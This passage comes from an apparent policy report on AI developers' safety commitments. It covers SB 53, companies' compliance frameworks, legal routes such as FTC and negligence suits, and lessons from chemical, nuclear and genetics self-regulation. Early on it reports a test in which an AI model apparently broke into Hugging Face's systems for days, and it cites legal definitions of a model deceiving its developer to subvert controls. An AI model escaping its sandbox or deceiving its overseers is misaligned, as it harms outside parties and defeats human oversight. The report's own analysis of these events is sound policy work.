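An early dispute over whether a developer had followed its framework came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "High" for cyberattacks. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It had no robust way to test for that ability. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies, reports that two outside commentators found the wording clear.

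Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, and no penalty over the release is publicly known. The case shows how much a legal duty to follow a framework depends on the framework's wording. OpenAI wrote the sentence at issue, and nobody outside the company had authority to settle its meaning before the launch.

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, calls this a mistake. The act's definitions largely explain why it was not covered. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack that the model carries out on its own counts only if the harm reaches the act's threshold for catastrophe. Deception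 counts without any injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk.

An AI model can break into another company's computers for days without its developer having to report it within 15 days. That reporting threshold seems too high, given how much near misses can reveal. California could require reports of any unauthorised access to an outside system, however little damage it did.

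SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a developer can still break the law in an incident it doesn't have to report. OpenAI's compliance document says, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default," meaning that OpenAI normally runs models in isolation and limits their outgoing connections. An investigator could reasonably ask whether the test that reached Hugging Face met that description. OpenAI would have some room to argue that it did, because the description includes the words "by default."

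Several states are investigating OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states seeking answers. California served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena doesn't establish that anyone broke the law, but it gives states the power to see records that OpenAI would prefer to keep private, which no voluntary commitment gave them.

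### Writing less to owe less

If the law binds a developer only to its written commitments, the legally safest choice is to commit to very little. Suppose one company promises ten safeguards and delivers nine, while another promises three and delivers all three. Only the first is in breach, though it is almost certainly the more careful company.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by writing a second document for regulators. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as its framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the one it keeps for the EU code. Its better-known Preparedness Framework remains in place for what OpenAI describes as its own approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

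The legal document is stronger than the Preparedness Framework in some ways. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the framework, and it uses California's definition of catastrophe, which has a much lower threshold. OpenAI also promises in it not to deploy a model without further measures if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels".

The legal document sorts models into three tiers of danger, but it doesn't define acceptable levels of risk or attach particular safeguards to any tier. Its top tier for cyberattacks covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, which is close to the "Critical" level that OpenAI decided Astra had reached. The Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards during development at that level, while the legal document requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable. In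 its most impressive act of restraint in 2026, OpenAI was therefore following a rule that California probably can't enforce.

The legal document also covers internal models less fully. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI says that it "may" seek advice from outside experts.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher adds that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it was designed to be easy to pass. This criticism comes from an advocate, and in Anthropic's favour, the framework covers cyberattacks, for which the current Responsible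 Scaling Policy has no threshold. Still, the promises people usually praise Anthropic for are mostly in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it did not write to comply with the law.

A company can reasonably be more cautious about promises that might land it in court, so keeping a voluntary policy separate from a legally binding one is not entirely a trick. If the law had bound the company to its most ambitious policy, it would probably have made that policy less ambitious. Keeping two documents may therefore have saved some of the better promises. The separation becomes a problem when the company gets public credit for the voluntary document but is legally responsible only for the other.

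SB 53 narrows this gap by forbidding frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company said it was following its voluntary policy when it wasn't, the attorney general could sue. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a promise that the company honestly meant and later withdrew would not be false.

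A large developer can also withdraw from its commitments easily. If it materially changes its legal framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could apparently weaken a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. Requiring 30 days' notice before a change takes effect would burden companies very little, except when they wanted to change a rule to allow a launch.

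The more thorough remedy is a minimum standard, so that developers cannot commit to less. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, argues that the lack of one is a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define good practice. That is a good argument against putting test scores in a statute, but a much weaker one against letting an expert body write the standards. Gallagher points to American accounting, in which an expert private board writes the standards and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government chooses the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop the methods.

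### Suing over a broken promise

A developer can also face action under laws that aren't specific to AI. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. This power gave some force to privacy policies, which companies once wrote mainly as they pleased. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises and put it under an order. The agency later decided that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

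The eight-year wait is typical of this route's weakness. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, only for breaking an order or a specific rule. It would also have to show that the safety promise mattered to customers. A bank that chose a model because of the developer's security policy would be a good witness, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals probably never read the policy. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball mentions late-September reports that the FTC was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

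A promise to a public official can be stronger than one to the public. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI signed a binding agreement with California's attorney general when it restructured in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model. The state could turn safety promises into obligations because OpenAI wanted something from it, and few other developers will need a similar favour.

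People harmed by a model can sue the developer for negligence, arguing that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. The developer's safety framework is useful evidence in such a case. If Hugging Face's lawyers could show that OpenAI had skipped a precaution it had itself described as necessary, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the precaution was unreasonable. The lawyers would still need to prove the cost of the break-in, and American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses.

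Industry-wide carelessness does not necessarily excuse a developer either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most tugs had no radio sets at the time, but the court held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. A developer that relied on marginal risk, or on its rivals' low standards, might also be held responsible.

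Liability works worst for the disasters that launch controls are mainly meant to prevent. A company that caused $500 billion of damage could not pay for most of it, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to be careful. It may also be impossible to prove which model helped a terrorist.

Securities law protects investors, and since November it has applied to Anthropic as a listed company. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they have to prove intent or recklessness. Courts tend to dismiss claims based on vague optimism, such as "we take safety seriously", so a precise false statement is riskier for the company. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that, after the 737 MAX crashes, it had misled investors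 about the plane's safety. But investors can sue only if they lose money, so they would have no claim over a reckless launch that raised the share price.

### The accord without a penalty

By comparison, the White House accord of September 2026 has very little legal force. It contains promises that SB 53 lacks, such as an outside audit for every signatory, but a company that breaks one faces no fine. A signatory that falsely told customers it had passed its audit could still face a deception claim under ordinary law. One that openly declined to hire an auditor would not have deceived anyone, and would face only the president's disapproval.

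The accord matters more because the state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and according to Gallagher it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks in their place. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's terms, pre-emption would make campaigning harder, because citizens who can now lobby state legislatures in California or New York would have to win in Congress. Developers could then offer the public much less and still avoid stronger laws.

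## Has self-regulation reduced harm in chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering?

If federal law displaced the state rules, the public would depend more on AI developers' voluntary promises. Chemical companies, nuclear operators and geneticists have made similar promises for decades, so researchers have had time to study whether these promises reduce harm. An effect is hard to find, partly because companies usually choose whether to join a scheme.

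Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scheme's members cut their pollution by 30% over ten years while companies outside it cut theirs by 35%. The members' cut would then be weak evidence that the scheme worked. But the comparison may be unfair because firms choose whether to join. Careful firms may join because they already meet the rules, and dirty firms may join to deflect criticism. Dirty firms also have more easy cuts left to make, so it isn't obvious which way the comparison is biased. Assigning membership at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors, would be the cleanest solution, but trade associations don't choose their members that way.

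### Responsible Care before outside audits

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the whole chemical industry, because most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

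The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as emergency planning, pollution and workers' safety. The codes specified what companies had to set up but let them choose their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

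Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, only a consultant saw individual companies' results at first. From 1996 the association gave the names of the slowest companies to a board committee, which urged them to do more. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association maintained that it had expelled nobody.

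The association also offered an optional check by industry managers and a few outsiders. They would confirm, for instance, that a company had a written plan for a transport accident, but not that the plan would work.

*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes two surveys by the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group. In 1992 the group phoned 192 member facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

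### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox's 2000 study, the best-known test of the programme, covers 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. US law requires factories above a certain size to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its line of business, and classed a plant as dirty for its kind if it released more than predicted.

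Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, so membership was a poor sign that a company was clean. Large and well-known firms were also more likely to belong. In the main models, members improved more slowly than non-members.

This second finding is less secure than people who cite it tend to suggest. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's unchanging characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That model estimates the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study gives good reason to doubt that the programme helped, but weaker reason to think it did harm.

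The industry as a whole nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the decade, but the faster progress after 1990 came from companies outside Responsible Care. Members kept improving at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which makes it harder to credit the programme with the general improvement.

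Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with the selection problem more directly. They used instrumental variables, which here were outside reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose local officials press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow now has more to gain from joining Responsible Care, and its membership will also cover a plant in Louisiana where nobody is applying pressure. Researchers can compare plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants whose owners had less reason to join.

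The final version of the study, published in 2013, followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase from joining offset nearly four years of that decline.

The method assumes that pressure in New Jersey affects pollution in Louisiana only through membership in Responsible Care. This assumption would fail if Dow developed a cleaner process for one plant and then used it at the other, but the error would make the programme look better than it was. The instrument used for firms with a single plant is easier to doubt. It is based partly on whether the firm belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and long-standing members may differ from other firms in ways that affect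 pollution.

The size of the effect also varies between versions of the study. An earlier version, with fewer plants, found no average reduction in pollution relative to plant size, and only some of its models showed an increase, of 7–9%. No version found that members polluted less on average.

King and Lenox offer a plausible explanation of how a programme for cutting pollution could increase it. Membership works as a kind of insurance, because a company can point to it after an accident as evidence of good practice. Campaigners and neighbours may relax, and the company then has less reason to spend money on reducing pollution that they can't easily see.

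### Accidents and reputations

The programme looks much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. The first method also gave a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants in certain kinds of accident, which is hard to reconcile with a reduction of three in accidents of all kinds. The finding that membership reduced accidents is therefore more believable than the 69.3% estimate.

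The same two researchers thus found that the programme reduced accidents but increased pollution. One likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while neighbours suffer most of the harm from pollution. Braithwaite expected voluntary programmes to follow a similar pattern.

The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme may have helped mainly in its early years, or that other companies caught up.

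Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how far an accident at one chemical company harmed the others. This spillover grew after Bhopal and shrank after Responsible Care began. Investors and the public had some reason to be calmer if accidents had become rarer. But pollution was no better, so a calmer public also put less pressure on companies that hadn't improved. An AI pledge could have the same result if people worry less about the next launch because developers have signed it.

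### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the American Chemistry Council decided to require every member to be certified by independent auditors. It was under pressure to offer something new because the law now required much of what its voluntary programme covered. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Companies must renew the certificate every three years.

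Many critics had asked for third-party certification, so the results are disappointing. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used 1996–2010 data on 821 chemical plants to compare members with non-members before and after certification was introduced. They found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

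Neither result rules out a modest benefit. But the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing goals, and a company can run such a system perfectly while setting easy goals. The accident result is less surprising if Li and colleagues are right that most plants already had their own reasons to avoid accidents.

### The audited standard that did better

In 1996, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 14001, a standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it requires a management system but sets no limit on pollution. A facility may declare that it meets the standard, but ISO strongly encourages outside certification, and certified facilities are audited every year.

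Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, compared 151 certified US facilities with more than 3,500 others regulated under the Clean Air Act. They estimated that certification cut the time a facility spent breaking air pollution rules by about 25 days a year. In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), they found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others.

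Much of the 25 days comes from a statistical adjustment. Before the adjustment, certified facilities broke the rules an average of 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. The larger figure depends on the assumption that the facilities that sought certification would otherwise have done worse than average. That may be right, since facilities that broke the rules about half the time were more likely to seek certification than those that always or never did. But the result then depends on how well Potoski and Prakash modelled the decision to join. They also warn that the facilities may have belonged to other voluntary programmes that account for some of the improvement.

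The wider literature is favourable but not very reliable. *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 94 studies. All 14 that looked at compliance with regulations found a benefit, as did 10 of the 16 that looked at air pollution. But 81% of the studies measured environmental effects by asking people, usually the managers responsible for the standard, for their impressions. Only 14% used databases of actual environmental impacts.

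More recently, ESG News' *ISO Sets New Global Standard for Environmental Performance* reports that a 1% rise in certificates goes with a 0.14% fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of economic output, but economies gaining certificates may be getting cleaner for other reasons.

If ISO 14001 did work better than Responsible Care, auditing can't be the whole explanation, because the chemical industry modelled its certification on ISO 14001. Pressure from customers may be part of it. Ford, for example, required its suppliers to be certified to ISO 14001, so a supplier that lost its certificate could lose an order. A Responsible Care member risked mainly its place in a trade association that had expelled nobody. The law also supported the better result, which concerned compliance with rules that inspectors enforced. Potoski and Prakash don't claim that the standard would work if those rules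 were weaker. Their caution fits Short and Toffel's finding that factories followed through on voluntary commitments more often when inspectors watched them closely.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the public, and American electricity companies saw that one badly run plant could ruin them all. By the end of the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect each other's plants. Barnett and King quote its founding chairman as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The regulation scholar Joseph Rees borrowed the phrase for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of INPO.

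Roughly every two years, an INPO team spends about two weeks at each plant. The team includes staff from other companies' plants, who know what a well-run control room looks like and which shortcuts people take. The team watches operators at work, examines maintenance and training, and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

INPO does not publish its ratings, but it shares them with the chief executives of nuclear companies, who care most about each other's opinion. Rees describes an annual meeting at which the head of INPO showed the chief executives how each company's plants had scored. The head of a poorly rated company faced colleagues who knew that an accident there could close their own plants too.

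Nuclear operators face financial and legal pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can also shut them down. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

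The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the NRC. INPO inspectors criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, promised improvements that did not last. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO judged the company's subsequent recovery plan inadequate because it did too little about the senior managers who had let the problem continue, and in January 1988 INPO took its criticism to the company's board. The president soon resigned and the chief executive retired early. The plant restarted in 1989.

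INPO had identified the right problem years earlier but could not make the company fix it. The NRC could close the plant, but INPO pressed hardest for new leadership, which an agency might have found awkward to demand. Together they did more than either had done alone. Still, operators were asleep in the control room after years of criticism from INPO, so the case is weak evidence that peer pressure works.

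The overall record improved substantially. A typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980, but less than once a year by the end of the 1990s. Unplanned shutdowns are a useful measure because they strain the equipment and often begin with a fault or a mistake. Reactors also ran for much more of the year, and no American reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island.

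It is very hard to determine how much of this is due to INPO. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying chemicals instead. The NRC also tightened its own rules after 1979, as INPO was starting work. Operators gained experience, and the owners of some troubled plants closed them. In the 1990s some states began to open their electricity markets to competition, which rewarded plants that broke down less often.

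Rees credits INPO with a large part of the improvement, and the detail about what its inspectors did makes this plausible. But this judgement rests on interviews and documents, without a comparison group. If INPO released its old ratings, researchers could check whether faults fell faster after a bad rating than the general trend would predict. INPO has preferred to keep them secret, arguing that staff speak more freely to inspectors who won't publish. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep INPO reports secret too.

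INPO and the NRC have also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had been leaking for years and had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks. A near miss like this may not show up in a plant's safety record until someone happens to find the damage.

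### The geneticists' pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium with genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses.

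About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to end the pause for most experiments but keep it for the most dangerous ones. Precautions for the permitted work would increase with the risk, so riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them.

These were conference recommendations that scientists could ignore. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, made them conditions for its grants. Universities had to set up committees to approve the work, and researchers who broke the rules could lose funding. The restraint was therefore voluntary for about two years, until academic scientists had a financial reason to comply. It remained voluntary for companies that took no NIH money.

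No one is known to have broken the 1974 moratorium. It was an easy promise to keep in several ways:

- It covered a narrow set of experiments and lasted only about seven months.
- Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders mostly knew each other.
- Scientists gain little from an experiment unless they publish it, and publication would have revealed the breach.
- Hardly anyone was yet making money from the technique. Genentech, the first well-known company to use it, started in 1976.
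- Scientists feared that Congress would write stricter rules if they didn't write their own.

In the release game, d was high because the wait was short, and q was high because a secret breach was almost worthless.

Later breaches show how grants helped enforce the rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with approved DNA, but still had to explain itself to a Senate committee. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his funding. Funders have less power over scientists who can get money elsewhere. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, although leading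 scientists had agreed in 2015 that such editing would be irresponsible. A court later sent him to prison, but the twins' edits could not be reversed.

The moratorium was sensible given what people knew in 1974, but it probably prevented little harm. Experiments soon suggested that the bacteria were much less dangerous than Berg's group had feared, and NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s. The episode is better evidence that researchers can pause their work for a few months than that such pauses save lives.

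### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA online. Some sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus or toxin, so many suppliers check each order and the customer's identity. Software compares the order with sequences from dangerous organisms, and staff look into anything suspicious before the company ships the DNA.

The leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening standard. The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity, which is excellent coverage for a voluntary scheme. But that figure overstates the protection, because a malicious customer will look for a supplier that doesn't screen rather than pick one at random.

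A DNA supplier also has good reason to skip screening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company fills 100,000 orders a year at $100 each and keeps 5% as profit, or $500,000. Screening that costs $2 an order would take $200,000 of that. It would also delay some innocent customers, who might switch to a faster rival. If a terrorist misused an order, nearly all the harm would fall on people other than the supplier. As DNA gets cheaper, screening takes a larger share of the price unless it gets cheaper too. Free screening software helps, but a trained person still has to judge the doubtful cases.

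Governments have mostly tried to use their buying power. The US government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In 2024 it told federally funded researchers that from April 2025 they must buy only from suppliers that screen. That could have worked much as the NIH rules did after Asilomar. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the end of 2025 no federal law required American suppliers to screen. Britain's 2024 guidance was also voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

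Nobody can measure how many attacks have been prevented by screening DNA orders. There is no known case of someone using mail-order DNA to cause an outbreak, but there might have been none without screening either. A more useful measure is how many disguised orders from authorised testers a supplier stops. Such tests have found gaps even among suppliers that screen. If a government ran them regularly and told large customers which suppliers had failed, skipping screening would become more expensive.

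### The cases against the four tests

The table applies the four tests of a credible promise to each scheme. Responsible Care has two rows because outside certification changed it.

| Scheme | Clear enough to break? | Reason to keep it when costly? | Can outsiders see a breach? | Does a breach have consequences? | Measured effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1989–2004 | Barely; companies chose their own targets | Weak, since all members shared the reputation | Rarely; companies assessed themselves | Pressure from peers, but no known expulsions | No reduction in pollution, possibly an increase; fewer accidents |
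| Responsible Care, certified from 2005 | Yes, for having a management system | A little stronger | Auditors can see a missing system | A company can lose its certificate | No detectable further effect on emissions or accidents |
| ISO 14001 | Yes, for having a management system | Yes, where customers demand the certificate | Auditors check each year | Possible loss of certificate and orders | Better compliance with the law; lower emissions in some studies |
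| INPO | Yes, through detailed operating standards | Strong; one accident could close every plant | Peers and the NRC can, but the public can't | Embarrassment, higher premiums, and a regulator that can close the plant | Large safety gains, with INPO's own share unknown |
| 1974 moratorium, then NIH rules | Yes | Strong, because the pause was short | Usually, once scientists publish | Lost reputation, and lost grants from 1976 | No known harm, but the danger was probably small |
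| DNA screening | Partly; suppliers use judgement in doubtful cases | Weak | Only through test orders | Usually little | Unknown |

INPO and the geneticists' rules do best on the four tests, but their effect on harm is the hardest to isolate. Responsible Care, which has the best data, had some of the weakest controls. The pattern is consistent with credible promises reducing harm, though six cases with such different dangers can't prove it.

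Self-regulation is harder to check in AI than in chemicals. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required every sizeable plant, member or not, to report its releases. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable public record covers AI models, and researchers might not find enough non-members to compare. A compulsory inventory of AI incidents would at least give later researchers some data. The split between accidents and pollution may also apply to AI. A developer has its own reasons to prevent the theft of its model, but fewer reasons to prevent someone from using the model to defraud a stranger.

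ISO 14001 suits a factory that runs the same process for years, but an AI developer may change its model several times between annual audits. ISO has also published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and large customers could require it of developers, as Ford required ISO 14001 of its suppliers. The certificate would show that a developer has a process for managing risk, but not that its newest model is safe.

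A disaster caused by one company's AI model would probably bring strict rules for all developers, much as an accident at one nuclear plant could for all operators. But the companies that founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) were mostly regional monopolies, and their state regulators often let them pass safety costs on to customers. AI also has no mutual insurer that every developer needs, and no American agency licenses models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. INPO leaves lobbying to other organisations, whereas the chemical industry ran Responsible Care through its lobby. An AI standards body could stay out of lobbying from the start, as INPO does, but its peer inspections would be much weaker without a regulator like the NRC to back them.

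The geneticists gave up a few months of research that none of them could sell, whereas a frontier developer might give up billions of dollars in revenue. A developer can also profit from a model that it never describes in public, and it doesn't depend on a single funder the way the geneticists depended on NIH and the SPICE team depended on EPSRC.

Screening DNA orders is the closest match to an AI company's filters. In both, a company checks requests for signs of danger, inconveniences some innocent customers, and worries about competitors that don't screen. But a DNA supplier has to make and ship every order, so it can refuse any of them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can run copies on their own computers, and the developer never sees their requests.

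## Have AI developers kept their commitments?

The leading AI developers have published most of the documents they promised, though some came late. It is much harder to tell whether they do what the documents describe. The evidence comes from scorecards, disputes over particular launches, and the companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

### Three scorecards

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that companies had done what they promised in 2023. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored AI companies' safety frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on a wider range of conduct.

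| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they scored | Public evidence that 16 companies met their White House commitments | The text of 12 frontier safety frameworks | The policies and conduct of nine companies |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | Grades from seven experts, using 37 indicators |
| Latest evidence | December 2024 | 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
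| Middle result | Average of 52% | Median of 18% | Median grade of D- |
| Best result | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Worst result | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

For the White House study, two researchers independently scored each company on all 30 indicators, using only what the company had published. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. A company got a point for an indicator if the team found a document showing that it had done what the indicator required.

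A zero therefore means that the team found no adequate document, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 companies. But describing defences in detail would help thieves, and some signatories hardly develop models. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so the others could probably say more without much risk.

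The companies had also promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws in their AI systems, for instance by paying them, and eight of the 16 scored zero on this promise. A lack of public documentation is stronger evidence of a broken promise here than it is for some other commitments. Outsiders can't respond to a reward scheme they don't know about, so a company that has published nothing about one probably doesn't have one.

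The scores can also overstate companies' performance. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but many of them had no models that generate either, so they had nothing to label. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%, which is still good.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may mean only that a company promised to do what it was already doing.

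The SaferAI study covers only what the companies wrote down, so it can't show whether any of them kept a promise. Stelling and colleagues took practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and looked for them in the companies' frameworks. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is the study's most useful number, because a developer can't easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it.

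No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The totals are low partly because the companies were measured against rules that older industries had decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Anthropic received its 34% before it decided to drop the promise to pause.

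In the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four got a lower grade this time and only Meta got a higher one. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

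That is a fair reading of what happened to the pause pledges, but the grades are weaker evidence. The index added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, so a lower grade may partly reflect new questions. The experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI risk, and its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, so the experts had less to credit them for. A company that made few promises and kept them could also get the same grade as one that made many and broke half.

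### Publishing a framework on time

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 was a good one to test, because anyone could look for the document.

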